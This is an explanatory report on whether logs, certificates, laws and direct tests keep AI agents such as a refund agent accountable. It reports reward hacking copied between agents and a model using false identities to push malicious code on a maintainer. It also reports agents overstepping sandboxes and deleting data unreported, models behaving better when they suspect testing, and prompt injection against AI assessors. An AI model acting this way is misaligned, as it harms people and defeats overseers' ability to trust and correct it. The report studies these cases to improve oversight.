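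The second record is most useful when it comes from a source the company cannot edit, such as a payment provider. A database log kept by another team at the company offers some protection against the agent and its developers, but less against senior management. For calls to the AI model, the model's provider may hold an independent copy. Dai and colleagues retrieved such copies for 708 calls, and all matched the researchers' own outside log exactly.

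There is no independent count of many of the refund agent's actions, such as opening customer accounts or issuing store credit through the company's own software. The company could record these actions at a gateway that the agent doesn't control, but the gateway would miss any that bypassed it. An auditor could also place 50 test orders, have the agent look each one up, and check that all 50 lookups appear in the export. This test can reveal a faulty log, but it can't prove that the log is complete. If no better record exists, the auditor should report that they couldn't determine whether the log is complete.

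### FedRAMP 20x

Evidence exports are increasingly machine-readable, so software can check them without a person reading them first. The main test of this approach is FedRAMP, the US government program that assesses cloud services for federal agencies. Its newer path, 20x, began as a pilot in 2025. *Automating the RMF* (Teuscher, 2025), a participant's report, describes a move from static documents to automated evidence and continuous reporting.

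20x is now the government's preferred path. Its new rules took effect for new 20x certifications on July 4, 2026, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *FedRAMP Releases Its Consolidated Rules for 2026* (2026). FedRAMP will stop accepting applications under the older path on June 11, 2027 (FedRAMP, *Propelling Change*, 2026).

FedRAMP's *Key Security Indicators* (2026) sets out security outcomes that a cloud provider has to show it achieves, including centralized, tamper-resistant logging and automatic inventories of systems. The provider must also keep a list of the events it logs and repeatedly confirm that it is logging them.

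FedRAMP's *Persistent Validation and Assessment*, which set the pilot's rules, required providers to repeat automated checks at least every three or seven days and manual ones every three months. An automated check run every three days would find a failed control after about 36 hours on average, and it can cover every server instead of a sample. According to FedRAMP's recap of the pilot, consistent file formats and clearly defined failure criteria sped up reviews. It is still unknown whether the services in the pilot suffer fewer breaches.

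The rules also direct assessors to examine the software that produces the evidence. In the pilot, assessors could use screenshots and other static output only to test the process that generated them. They had to find out whether the automated checks worked and covered every system on the provider's list. FedRAMP's *Independent Verification and Validation* (2026) now requires assessors to verify the actual security measures, reading the underlying code where appropriate.

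Some rules protect the later steps of the export. A provider remains responsible for the accuracy and completeness of its evidence even if an outside tool supplied it (FedRAMP, 2026). Under FedRAMP's guidance, the provider places the assessor's summaries in its own records, but the assessor must confirm that the meaning of the summaries has not changed.

Machine-readable evidence can still be false. A file can contain "refund approval required: yes" in a valid format even if the payment software doesn't enforce the rule. The indicators also cover the security of a cloud service, not wrongful refunds.

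Automation also concentrates mistakes. Suppose 500 companies lack a working refund limit, and each hires a separate auditor with a 10% chance of overlooking this. About 50 companies would wrongly pass. If all 500 instead used the same automated check, with a 10% chance that it was built in a way that misses the problem, the expected number would still be 50, but either none or all 500 would wrongly pass. The prewritten conclusions alleged at Delve would be an extreme case. But an assessor can examine a shared check closely once, and a single correction helps every company that uses it.

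Another danger is that a check stops running without anyone noticing. The pilot's rules required providers to treat such a failure as a vulnerability, just like a problem the check had found.

### AI agents as collectors and assessors

Companies have begun to give this work to AI agents. The assessment firm Schellman writes that FedRAMP designed its new rule set for people to feed directly into a language model or compliance tool. Anecdotes, which sells a compliance platform built on AI agents, says the jobs include collecting evidence, matching it to the indicators and writing summaries. A single product could therefore control most of the steps between the log and the export. If it omitted store credit from the evidence it collected, its summary would probably omit it too.

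Dai and colleagues tested how well AI models assess agents' logs. Three models from different vendors correctly identified the fault in a coding task in 74% to 91% of runs. But they overstated, by 18 to 55 percentage points, the share of their evidence that rested on something other than the agent's own words.

The models also had trouble noticing carefully altered records:

| Reader | Altered records it flagged | Unaltered records it wrongly flagged |
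|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 49% | 5% |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 49% | 20% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 85% | 42% |
| Human volunteers, majority of three | 37% | 10% |

Human review evidently does not solve the problem, although these volunteers were not professional auditors. If someone altered ten of a company's 1,000 records, then at the rates in the table, Claude would catch about five and wrongly flag about 50. Gemini would catch eight or nine and wrongly flag more than 400.

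A stronger model would probably notice more of the clumsy changes, but Zhao's argument would still apply. If two different histories leave the same log, no reader, however intelligent, can tell from the log alone which one happened. Dai and colleagues got their best results from simple code that compared two independently kept logs line by line. The refund company could use ordinary software to match its refunds with the payment provider's list, and save the AI model for work that requires reading, such as comparing a shopper's story with the delivery record.

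An AI assessor also creates a new way to attack the audit. The log contains messages from shoppers, and a fraudster could write one that instructs the assessor to treat the refund as approved. The company can test for this by planting such messages and some altered entries among ordinary records, then counting how many the assessor catches.

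## Whether recording an agent's actions prevents harm

Even a complete and accurate log describes refunds the agent has already issued, so it reduces harm only if it leads someone to act differently.

### What a record needs around it

A record can reduce harm in five ways, each of which depends on something besides the record:

| How the record could help | What else must exist |
|---|---|
| It deters the actor | The actor knows about the log, expects someone to read it and has something to lose |
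| It triggers an alarm | A rule that recognizes the harm, and someone on duty with the power to stop the agent |
| It speeds repair | A way to undo the action, such as a backup or a payment the company can recall |
| It supports a penalty | An entry that identifies who was responsible, and a contract or authority that can punish them |
| It teaches a lesson for the next version | An investigator, enough detail to reconstruct the case, and a developer who makes the change and tests it |

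After Replit's agent deleted a live database, the rollback function made it possible to recover the data, which a log of the delete command would not have done.

Penalties work on people more readily than on software. A company can discipline an employee who misuses its agent's account, and a shop can use the log of the agent's actions in a lawsuit against the company, but nobody can fine the model, and its developer can only retrain or withdraw it.

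### How much the delay matters

A simple model shows where a log fits in:

Expected harm = rate of harmful attempts × share not blocked × loss per attempt

The loss often grows with the delay before someone intervenes:

Loss = immediate loss + (loss per hour × hours of delay)

Unless it deters someone, a log alone affects only how long harmful actions go undetected, and only if a person or program reads it. Delays in detection are especially harmful with agents because they work so fast. An agent that makes 30 calls a minute makes 7,200 in four hours, and can make about 1.3 million between reviews if someone checks its log every 30 days.

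Suppose that fraudsters discover a wording that could fool the refund agent twice a year. The company's controls block half of these schemes. When a scheme gets through, the agent pays five false claims of $180 every hour until someone steps in. The expected yearly loss depends on both the controls and the delay:

| Share of schemes the controls block | Someone intervenes after 30 days | Someone intervenes after four hours |
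|---|---|---|
| 50% | $648,000 | $3,600 |
| 90% | $129,600 | $720 |

Cutting the delay from 30 days to four hours reduces the expected loss by a factor of 180, while the better controls reduce it by a factor of five. When a loss builds up gradually, reading the log promptly can reduce the expected loss more than much stronger prevention does.

Reading an agent's log promptly prevents much less harm when the harm happens all at once. If the agent sends a shopper's home address to a stranger, nobody can take the address back four hours later. Suppose there are ten such attempts a year, and each one that succeeds costs the shopper $5,000. Controls that block half of them leave an expected loss of $25,000 a year, and controls that block 90% leave $5,000. Reading the log sooner barely changes either figure, although an early warning might help the shopper take precautions.

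### Controls that act beforehand

Spending limits, narrow permissions and approvals can stop an action before it does damage. Narrow permissions are usually the simplest of the three. If the refund agent's account cannot issue store credit, a fraudulent request for credit will fail however it is worded, even if nobody recognizes it as fraud.

A spending limit can also shorten the delay. Suppose the payment software pauses the agent whenever the day's refunds run $2,000 above the usual total. At $900 an hour, the scheme in the example would trigger the pause in a little over two hours, even if nobody had opened the log. The limit would also cause false alarms on busy days, and honest shoppers would have to wait. Logging doesn't cause these waits, which is one reason a company might prefer it.

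Approvals are harder to scale. If an agent made 30 calls a minute and a person needed ten seconds to consider each one, the company would need five people working at all times. It therefore has to reserve approvals for a few important actions, such as refunds above $200.

Even then, approval can become a habit. With 6,000 large refunds a year, a supervisor sees about 16 a day. If 1% are fraudulent, a bad request arrives about every six days, and almost every quick "yes" is right. A supervisor who examines one request in five, and always recognizes fraud when examining a request, blocks 20% of the bad refunds. The company's model should use that 20%, not the 100% approval rate in the log.

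### Electronic logs in trucks

The closest natural experiment to mandatory agent logging comes from American trucking. Federal rules limit drivers' hours to prevent fatigue-related accidents. Congressional Research Service's *The Hours of Service (HOS) Rule for Commercial Truck Drivers* (2020) gives the main limits as 11 hours of driving within a working day of up to 14 hours, followed by at least 10 hours off. Drivers had long recorded their hours in paper logbooks, which they could falsify. From December 18, 2017, the government required nearly all of them to use electronic logging devices, which are much harder to manipulate. The government had estimated that this change would prevent 1,844 crashes and 26 deaths a year.

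Scott, Balthrop and Miller (2021), in *Unintended responses to IT-enabled monitoring*, compared small trucking companies, which mostly installed the devices because they had to, with a control group of eight large companies that had adopted them years earlier. Their data, described in University of Arkansas' *New research questions benefits of federally mandated truck monitoring devices*, covered four million roadside inspections and all federally recordable crashes between January 2017 and September 1, 2018. The researchers used difference-in-differences, as Kwon and Johnson did with hospitals.

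After the devices became mandatory, companies with a single truck had 43% fewer violations of the hours rules but 26% more violations for unsafe driving, such as speeding and following too closely. Crashes at small companies did not fall relative to those at large companies, and may have risen.

Scott and colleagues call this pattern "offense displacement," meaning that people commit fewer of the offenses a device records and more of the ones it doesn't. Most of these drivers earn more by covering more miles, so a driver who can no longer hide an extra hour at the wheel can recover some of the lost income by driving faster.

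Crashes might also not fall much because most of them probably don't involve fatigue. The Congressional Research Service cites an estimate that up to 20% of bus and large truck crashes involve fatigued drivers. If 43% fewer violations meant 43% fewer fatigue crashes, total crashes would fall by less than 9%, which a modest increase in speeding could cancel out.

The size of the penalties and the chance of an inspection also seem to matter. MHL News' *Did the ELD Mandate Reduce Accidents?*, an earlier analysis of raw counts by the same researchers, found intentional violations of the hours rules in 10.6% of inspections of independent drivers before the mandate, 8.0% in its first months, and 6.0% after April 2018, when the government raised the penalties for driving without a device. The share then leveled off. The researchers suggest that some drivers kept breaking the rules because inspections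 were rare enough to make it worthwhile.

The study covers less than nine months after the mandate, and eight large companies are an imperfect comparison for thousands of one-truck businesses. The conclusion about crashes held when the researchers adjusted for shipment volumes and the number of small companies. The rise in unsafe-driving violations is a little less certain, because officers who found fewer falsified logs may have spent more time looking for speeding. A separate study by Elking (2022), which used deaths instead of inspections, also found that the mandate did not reduce deaths.

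The comparison with agents is useful mainly because drivers already kept logs before the mandate. The mandate replaced logs that drivers could alter with ones that resisted tampering, much as a company does when it adds a hash chain to an agent's log. This change made drivers follow the rule that the logs tracked, but there was no sign that the roads became safer.

The comparison is weaker in other respects. The devices recorded hours but not dangerous driving, while an agent's log can cover every call it makes, which leaves fewer unrecorded ways to misbehave. Software can also read the log and stop the agent within seconds, whereas an inspector might check a truck days after the offense. And an agent loses no wages when a rule slows it down. But the people who run it may have targets to meet, and the engineer who lets an agent split a $380 refund to avoid the approval count is in much the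 same position as the driver who speeds.

### What insurers found

Insurance data are more favorable to recording. Woods and Seymour report in *Evidence-based cybersecurity policy?* that "logging and monitoring" ranked fourth among the eleven controls in Marsh McLennan's 2023 analysis of cyber claims. The third-ranked control scored 2.23, so logging and monitoring scored at most that, which would mean that firms with the control had about 55% fewer events than firms without it.

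Like Marsh McLennan's other scores, this one probably reflects, in part, other things that well-run firms do. The category also combines logging with monitoring. A firm that keeps full logs but never reads them might answer the question differently from one with staff watching for alarms overnight, but the published score does not separate the effect of logging from that of monitoring.

The insurance result and the truck result can both be right. An intruder in a company's network often needs time to find valuable data or spread malicious software, so a security team that notices the break-in can act before there is any loss to claim for. Woods and Seymour also cite IBM data in which all four types of monitoring studied were associated with lower incident costs, as the model would predict if monitoring shortens the delay.

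A refund agent gives its owner less warning because it starts with valid access and its first harmful call may send the money. Monitoring should work best against agent failures that take many steps, such as gradually collecting customer records, and worst against those that take only one.

### Are agents deterred?

A log may deter the people who work with an agent. An employee is less likely to issue improper refunds through the agent's account if the log can show who was using it. It is much less clear whether a log deters the agent itself, because an agent has no job or savings to lose and may not know the log exists.

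*Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking* (Vaid, 2026) tested how agents respond when they can see that another agent was caught cheating. Its 17 experiments gave about 20,000 agents programming problems that each included one faulty test, which correct code always failed. An honest agent could submit the correct code anyway or report the fault. A cheating agent violated its instructions by writing code to produce the wrong answer that the test expected.

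In most experiments, the agents could open a shared record of their teammates' work. Of the agents that saw in the record that a teammate's cheat had passed, 94% cheated too, compared with 4% when the record contained only honest work.

In one experiment, an AI reviewer blocked nearly every cheat, but other agents seem to have learned how to cheat from the record of what it rejected. The reviewer read each submission and approved only 1 of 172 cheats. Other agents then saw the cheats, nearly all marked as rejected, and 34% of these agents cheated. In a separate experiment, only 4 of 68 agents (6%) cheated when they saw an empty record and were not told how acceptance worked.

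A stronger response worked somewhat better. When Vaid added one line to the record of an accepted cheat, stating that an audit had reversed the acceptance and that the cheater had been penalized, copying fell from 96% to 68%. This is the closest the experiments come to deterrence. But because the line reported both the reversal and the penalty, the agents may have responded only to the news that the method was unacceptable.

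Warnings worked better when they came early. In teams where one agent had cheated and the record did not label the cheat as accepted, 61 of 80 agents copied it. Only 12 did so after one warning from an honest teammate, and 2 after two warnings. In another experiment, where the warning came after the system had accepted the cheat, 82% of agents still cheated.

The results depend heavily on the model. Most of the experiments used a single OpenAI model. Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 never cheated, and it reported the faulty test in all 84 cases where it could see an accepted cheat. Every task was a programming problem with one faulty test, and Vaid planted the first cheat in most of the experiments, so the percentages are weak evidence of how often agents cheat in ordinary work.

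Unlike an audit log, Vaid's shared record was something the agents could read. The refund company would be at risk if its agents used a shared memory to look up how they handled earlier cases. If one agent has split a $380 refund, the others might find the trick there even if a reviewer marked it as a violation. The company could keep rejected actions in the audit log and out of the agents' memory. Vaid recommends testing whether removing rejected cheats stops them from spreading, which the experiments did not do.

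### How records helped after a real incident

In July 2026, the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, investigated agents that had acted against real people during one of its own tests. The agents' task was to break into a simulated network. AISI had deliberately given them internet access and switched off the developers' safeguards against cyber misuse, so the models differed from the versions available to the public. Errors in some of the task instructions also made the task look impossible by permitted means.

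According to AISI's *Incident Report*, agents took unsanctioned actions in 10 of 122 runs. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) confirms that nine of these were among Claude Mythos 5's 43 runs. In the most serious case, the model tried to get malicious code into a public software project and used false identities to pressure the maintainer to accept it. The maintainer refused, and AISI found no resulting harm.

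The timing fits the simple model. The activity began on July 25, but AISI did not discover it until July 28, when its security team noticed unusual network traffic. The team then stopped every run within an hour. A rate of 30 calls a minute would produce about 130,000 calls in three days and 1,800 in an hour. AISI acknowledges that the alert came from general monitoring, and that monitoring designed for the test could have flagged or blocked the behavior sooner.

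The records were far more useful for finding out why the attack happened. During the incident, Mythos 5 described the people it was targeting as simulated characters. If that was an honest mistake, clearer information might have prevented the attack. In *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026) used the recorded run to test this explanation. They took the summary of the model's work from just before it submitted the malicious code, added facts showing that the maintainer was a real outsider, and let the model continue in a simulation with no internet access.

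With 16 such clarifications, Mythos 5 continued the attack in all 25 runs. When the researchers asked it directly, in the same circumstances, it usually answered that the attack would harm a real person, so a lack of information was not the main problem. A section explicitly telling it not to attack worked much better, but the model still continued the attack in 3 of 25 runs, too many for a company to rely on an instruction alone.

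For this experiment, the researchers needed a record of the model's earlier work detailed enough to restart it, which a log of times and account names could not have provided. They call the model's written reasoning "crucial" to understanding the incident. They also warn that they had no clear way to verify this reasoning, because it came from the model under investigation.

The same reasoning can keep an alarm from going off. Mythos 5 often gave poor arguments for believing that its target was simulated. For example, it cited a file in the project for an AI coding assistant, but many human programmers use such assistants. In a separate incident, Anthropic concluded that its after-the-fact monitor would probably not have flagged the model, because the model's reasoning made its actions look justified. An alarm for the refund agent should therefore respond to the payments the agent makes,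 regardless of how it explains them.

Järviniemi and colleagues also ran eight models through 100 simulated scenarios to see whether the behavior was more widespread. Mythos 5 tried to deliver malicious code to an outsider in 60% of its runs, GPT-6 Astra in 32%, and Claude Opus 5.5 in none, although GPT-6 Astra usually stated that its tool results were fabricated. When Mythos 5 did not try, the main reason in its written reasoning was a practical barrier, such as being unable to create an account, rather than the attack being harmful or out of bounds. Practical barriers therefore protect against a model like Mythos 5 better than records of its actions do.

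The newer Anthropic models attacked much less often than Mythos 5, but they also suspected more often that their conduct was being tested. The researchers could not tell how much of the improvement came from better behavior rather than better recognition of tests. If recognition explains it, these models do respond to the belief that someone is watching, and might behave worse when they don't suspect it. A more direct test of deterrence would compare agents that were told about an audit log with agents that were not, but neither AISI nor Vaid made this comparison.

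AISI's lessons from the incident were mostly about preventing harmful actions. It is restricting network access during tests, requiring staff to justify any use of the internet, and adding monitoring that can block actions as they happen. According to Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts*, the company paused some of its riskier training for several weeks after incidents in its own testing, built a program to detect similar behavior in that training, and extended its monitoring of agents inside the company. Neither organization has yet shown that these changes reduced the number of incidents.

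Such records may help a company prevent its own next accident, but other developers can learn from them only if someone publishes what the investigators found. GovAI's *Improving Frontier AI Incident Reporting Regimes* argues that current rules do not reliably ensure that companies report serious incidents, that outsiders investigate them, or that the industry acts on the results. The public learned of the recent incidents through independent research and through disclosures by AI developers, affected companies and government testers.

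## Certificates, laws and direct tests for AI agents

Before choosing a supplier of refund agents, a shop can ask for a certificate, proof that the supplier obeys the relevant laws, or the results of tests on the agent itself. How much the shop learns from these depends mainly on whether anyone tried to make the agent misbehave.

### What the certificates ask for

ISO/IEC 42001, published in December 2023, is a management-system standard for AI, structured much like ISO/IEC 27001. A company has to carry out the usual risk assessment, internal audit and management review, write an AI policy, and assess how its AI systems could affect people. An annex lists 38 controls, and the company may omit any of them if it justifies doing so in writing. One control is to keep event logs, at least while the system is in use. Another is to test the system, but the company chooses the tests and sets the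 passing result.

As with ISO/IEC 27001, the assessor reviews documents and then checks that the company follows its own process. For the refund agent, the assessor might ask for the risk assessment that led to the $200 limit. The standard does not require the assessor to test the agent by sending it a false story about a lost parcel.

AIUC-1 comes much closer to doing that. The Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company (AIUC), a startup that arranges insurance for AI agents, wrote it in 2025, and it is the agent standard that the AICPA now backs. It covers security, safety, reliability, data and privacy, accountability, and effects on society. An auditor checks a company's policies and technical settings, and outside testers try to trick the agent into ignoring its instructions, giving false answers or misusing its tools. The certificate lasts a year, but the testers must repeat their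 work at least every three months.

Vendors have started to build AIUC-1 into their products. Credo AI, which sells software for managing AI risks, added the standard to its platform in September 2026. Its announcement opened with an incident in which OpenAI's models, during internal tests, got around the controls that isolated them from the internet and reached systems at Hugging Face, another AI company. The incident is a good reason to test agents, but it does not show that AIUC-1 certification would have stopped the models.

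SOC 2 has no criteria specific to AI. An auditor can still test controls that affect an agent, such as limits on who may edit its prompt and a requirement that someone approve each change. If the audit includes the optional "processing integrity" category, the auditor also considers whether the system processes transactions accurately and with authorization. But no criterion covers how often shoppers can persuade the agent to issue a wrongful refund.

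### The EU's logging duties

The European Union's AI Act requires logging only for AI systems that it classifies as high-risk. An agent that screens job applicants or assesses people's creditworthiness would usually qualify. The refund agent probably would not, because customer service is not on the Act's list of high-risk uses.

Three articles divide the work:

- Article 12 requires a high-risk system to be able to record events automatically throughout its lifetime. The log has to help people identify risks, spot major changes to the system and monitor how it operates.
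- Article 19 requires the provider, usually the company that developed the system, to keep the logs under its control for at least six months.
- Article 26 requires the deployer, the organization that uses the system, to do the same with the logs it controls. The deployer must also monitor the system and assign competent people to oversee it.

The EU has postponed these duties, which were to apply from August 2, 2026. They will now apply to listed uses such as hiring and credit from December 2, 2027, and to AI built into products already covered by EU safety law from August 2, 2028.

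Article 12 specifies the purposes of the log but, except for some biometric systems, not its contents. A provider could therefore argue that a list of times, applicants and decisions is enough, even if it omits what the agent read before each decision. Article 12 also doesn't require the log to be tamper-evident. The minimum retention period is six months, so the log may no longer exist when a rejected applicant sues a year later.

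For most listed uses, the provider assesses whether its own system meets the Act's requirements, and no outside body has to confirm the result. Regulators can demand the logs afterwards and impose fines of up to €15 million or 3% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher for a large company. If regulators do check, that is a much stronger consequence than anything in SOC 2.

The table sorts the main requirements of the four instruments by the kind of evidence they produce:

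| Instrument | Documents | Records | Tested behavior |
|---|---|---|---|
| ISO/IEC 42001 | AI policy, risk and impact assessments, reasons for omitting controls | Event logs, internal audit results | Tests that the company chooses |
| AIUC-1 | Policies, plans for failures, named people responsible | Logs of the agent's activity | Outside attacks and tool-use tests, at least every three months |
| SOC 2 | System description, management's assertion | Samples of approvals, access changes and alerts | The company's controls, with no required test of the model |
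| EU AI Act, high-risk systems | Technical documentation, instructions for deployers | Automatic logs, kept for at least six months | Accuracy and robustness, mostly tested by the provider |

Only AIUC-1 requires an outside party to test the agent's behavior repeatedly. A buyer relying on any of the other three should ask for test results separately.

### Auditors for the largest AI developers

The refund company can control its payment software, but it depends on another company for the model. Six companies, most of them leading model developers, have now promised to let auditors in. On September 29, 2026, the heads of Google, Anthropic, Meta, Nvidia and xAI and the president of OpenAI signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, the Trump administration's term for AI. Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, describes four layers:

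1. Internal controls monitor a model's capabilities and conduct during training and use, and should keep it from hacking or entering technical systems in unintended ways.
2. An internal team checks that these controls work and that the company fixes any problems.
3. An independent external auditor or evaluator assesses whether the controls work.
4. An independent committee of the board receives reports from the internal teams and the auditors, and makes sure the company acts on them.

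The wording about hacking addresses harm that has already occurred. Mascellino reports that Anthropic had disclosed four cases in which its models entered other organizations' systems without authorization, and that OpenAI and Meta had also disclosed incidents during testing. So the requirement at least addresses the right problem, which some older standards do not.

The accord had no deadlines until the companies met the administration's AI task force on December 3. *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to 'monitor model safety'* (Stan, 2026) lists the dates they agreed on. By December 31, 2026, each company is to form its internal team, hire an external auditor and announce a timetable for technical safety controls. By January 31, 2027, it is to have minimum internal standards for those controls. The companies "will aim" to have their board committees meet by then too, according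 to the White House statement quoted in The Jerusalem Post's *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor*.

Under this timetable, a company can hire its auditor a month before it has standards for the auditor to use. If each company writes its own standards, auditors could report full compliance at two companies with very different safeguards. The signatories have agreed to meet regularly to develop common standards, which would reduce this problem.

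Stan also points out that the auditors have no set finish date. The pledges are voluntary and create no new legal duty, although Trump called the accord morally binding, according to Mascellino. A company that missed every deadline would face embarrassment and perhaps political pressure, but no fine. Because the auditors report to a committee of the board, the refund company may never learn what they found.

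### What an outside reviewer can correct

METR, a nonprofit that evaluates advanced AI models, has already done the kind of work the accord calls for. In August 2026, Anthropic published a report on the risks of its models, including the risk that AI would speed up AI research. The company judged that AI assistance was making its research significantly faster but not yet twice as fast, according to Benzinga's *Anthropic Raises AI Risk Concerns* (2026).

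METR also read the private version. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) compares it with the public one. In the private text, Anthropic's central estimate was just below two. The company thought this was more likely too high than too low, but said that exceeding two overall seemed "plausible". METR calculated from the private figures that one leading indicator implied a factor of 1.97, and suggested that "roughly two" would have told readers more than "less than two".

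The public wording was literally consistent with 1.97, so an auditor who checked only for false statements might have passed it. The correction mattered because Anthropic had set an early warning threshold. In METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), the reviewers agreed with Anthropic that the catastrophic risk from its July models was low, but thought those models had plausibly already crossed the threshold.

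This took far more access than an ordinary audit provides. The equivalent of about two and a half full-time METR staff worked at Anthropic for more than eleven weeks. They held about fifteen interviews and examined internal data on benchmarks, computing power, headcount and AI use, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026). METR used Anthropic's models for free but took no payment.

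Even so, METR could not measure the speed-up precisely. Its main analysis estimated that scores on a capability index were rising 1.9 times as fast as before October 2025, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. Other reasonable analyses gave figures from 1.1 to 2.9. An outside reviewer could show that "less than two" was overconfident, but not that the true figure was above two.

Readers have to take much of this on trust. *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (METR, 2026) discloses that Anthropic redacted more than half of the evidence the reviewers found most informative. Anthropic said the information could speed up other AI developers, which is a legitimate concern. But METR adds that much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations, and an outside expert who disagreed with METR's reading would not have the evidence needed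 to dispute it.

METR limited the damage by negotiating the right to disclose that redactions had occurred and whether its findings depended on them. It also published a table of the important evidence it could and could not discuss. An auditor of the refund company could do the same. For example, it could report that the client removed 400 entries and that the audit's conclusion depends on 30 of them, which would be far more useful than a summary that doesn't mention the removals.

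More access may bring more redaction. *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026), an earlier review of another part of the August report, relied only on Anthropic's internal version of the report. Anthropic could have vetoed publication but made no redactions, as the reviewers had seen less that was worth hiding. But the trade-off between access and redaction isn't fixed. For its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*, a pilot with Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI, METR stated that no further redacted information was important to its conclusions, except where the report noted otherwise.

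Reviewers can also get a company to revise its claims. In its *Review of “Risks from automated R&D” section in the Anthropic Risk Report*, METR (2026) judged that Anthropic's February 2026 report did not adequately support its conclusion that the risk from automated research was very low. METR then expected Anthropic to change the public version as the reviewers had anticipated. Better documents help the public judge a company, but neither review measured whether Anthropic's models did less harm afterwards.

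### Compulsory audits in New York City

New York City required one kind of AI audit before the White House accord existed. Local Law 144, which the city has enforced since July 2023, covers employers that use certain automated tools to screen job applicants. They must have an independent auditor check the tool for bias every year, post a summary of the results, and tell applicants about the tool.

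The auditor calculates an impact ratio for each sex and for racial and ethnic groups:

impact ratio = selection rate of the group ÷ selection rate of the most-selected group

If a tool selects 30% of women and 40% of men, the ratio for women is 0.75. The law does not set a minimum, so an employer with a ratio of 0.4 can comply by posting it.

Wright and colleagues (2024), in *Null Compliance*, had 155 student investigators search the websites of 391 employers as a job applicant might. They found 18 audit reports and 13 notices to applicants. Fewer than 5% of the employers had posted an audit report, but the rest didn't necessarily break the law. An employer needs an audit only if its tool substantially assists or replaces human judgment, and the employer largely decides for itself whether its tool does. Outsiders can't distinguish an employer without a covered tool from one that ignored the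 law.

This also makes the posted audits an unreliable measure of bias across the city, because an employer with an embarrassing ratio has a reason to decide that the law does not cover its tool. The published results therefore probably look better than the unpublished ones would.

*Enforcement of Local Law 144* (2025), a later audit by the state comptroller's office, found that the responsible city department had received only two complaints in about two years. The department had checked 32 companies and found one instance of possible non-compliance. When the auditors checked the same companies, they found at least 17. The auditors also made test calls about these tools to the city's information line, and three-quarters of the calls did not reach the department.

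Relying on complaints was unlikely to work, because applicants rarely know that software rejected them. Shoppers, likewise, rarely know when an agent has revealed their address to a stranger. Neither Wright and colleagues nor the comptroller measured whether the law reduced discrimination. With so few published audits, any effect on hiring across the city would be very hard to detect.

### No comparison of certified and uncertified agents

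No published study appears to compare incident rates between certified and uncertified deployments of AI agents. AIUC-1 is too new to have a long record, and sample size is a problem here, as it is in breach studies. AIUC is well placed to start such a study because it insures agents and could count claims, but it would also need claims from comparable uncertified agents.

Lists of incidents cannot show whether certification reduces harm. METR's *Documented AI Agent Incidents* collects cases from several sources, 18 of them from METR's own tests. In 25 of the cases, the agent both overstepped its limits and deceived someone. None of the agents disabled a monitor or erased evidence from its logs, and METR concludes that routine monitoring could have caught every case if someone had applied it. This supports monitoring, but the list does not give the number of agents in use, which is needed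 to calculate incident rates. Certified companies with 30 incidents would have a lower rate than uncertified companies with 10 if the certified companies ran 90% of the agents.

Individual cases don't show whether certification reduces harm either. Anthropic announced an ISO/IEC 42001 certificate in January 2025, well before it disclosed that its models had entered other organizations' systems. The certificate did not prevent those incidents, but nobody knows whether there would have been more without it.

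Surveys by companies that sell security products offer bigger numbers. IBM's *Cost of a Data Breach Report 2025* found that 13% of the organizations it studied had suffered a breach of an AI model or application, and that 97% of those lacked proper access controls for AI. This sounds like strong evidence for access controls, but it depends on how many of the other organizations lacked them:

- If 97% of the organizations without a breach also lacked the controls, the risk was 13% with or without them.
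- If only 60% lacked them, the risk was about 19% for organizations without the controls and 1% for organizations with them.

Even the second result would be a correlation, since organizations with such controls are probably careful in other ways too.

### Testing what agents do

A direct test doesn't depend on which companies choose to get certified. The tester gives an agent a task and counts how often it misbehaves.

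The security startup Gray Swan launched its *Frontier Hazard Tracker* in early December 2026. The tracker includes a test of how often agents cheat on ordinary tasks. It covers 20 models. Faisal (2026) reports in *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals* that each model works through 25 scenarios in 11 environments, with five repeats of every variant. Cheating includes tampering with the scoring, reaching a goal in a way that defeats its purpose, and crossing a boundary. One agent, asked to free up space in a storage area that several teams shared, deleted a 9,100-megabyte file that another team was still using and finished without reporting the deletion.

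OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cheated in 0.8% of runs and Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash in 62.8%. Two Google models from the same month also differed, with Gemini 4 Neon cheating in 8.0% of runs and Gemini 4 Hydrogen in 18.6%.

Certificates that cover the company rather than the agent do not reflect these differences. The refund company could replace a model that cheats in 1% of such tests with one that cheats in 60%, and its ISO/IEC 42001 certificate could remain valid. The assessor might eventually ask whether the company had reviewed the change, but a shop that saw only the certificate would not know the model had changed.

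The scores are averages across scenarios, though. Gemini 4 Neon's 8.0% could mean that it cheated in 8% of the runs of each scenario, or that it cheated every time in two scenarios and never in the other 23. If one of those two involved payments, the refund company should avoid the model. If neither did, 8.0% might greatly overstate the company's risk.

### Switching one control on and off

A company can use the same method to test whether a control works. It connects a copy of the refund agent to a fake payment system and sends it a set of fraudulent and honest requests. Then it runs the same requests again with one control switched off. The model, prompt and requests are the same in both runs, so any difference in the results comes from the control or from chance.

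This is far cheaper than comparing organizations, partly because the tester can choose situations in which harm is common. The formula used earlier for breaches also gives the number of runs needed here, again with 80% power and 5% significance. The last column assumes that a run costs 50 cents:

| Wrongful refunds with the control off | With the control on | Runs needed in each version | Cost of both versions |
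|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 2% | 135 | $135 |
| 10% | 5% | about 430 | $430 |
| 1% | 0.5% | about 4,700 | $4,700 |
| 0.1% | 0.05% | about 47,000 | $47,000 |

The refund company could finish the first test in an afternoon, while a study comparing certified and uncertified companies might need 14,600 organizations and a year of waiting.

The runs have to include enough different requests, because a company that sends the same five stories 27 times each learns little about any other story. The company should also count the legitimate refunds that each version delays or refuses, since a control that blocks every refund would stop all fraud.

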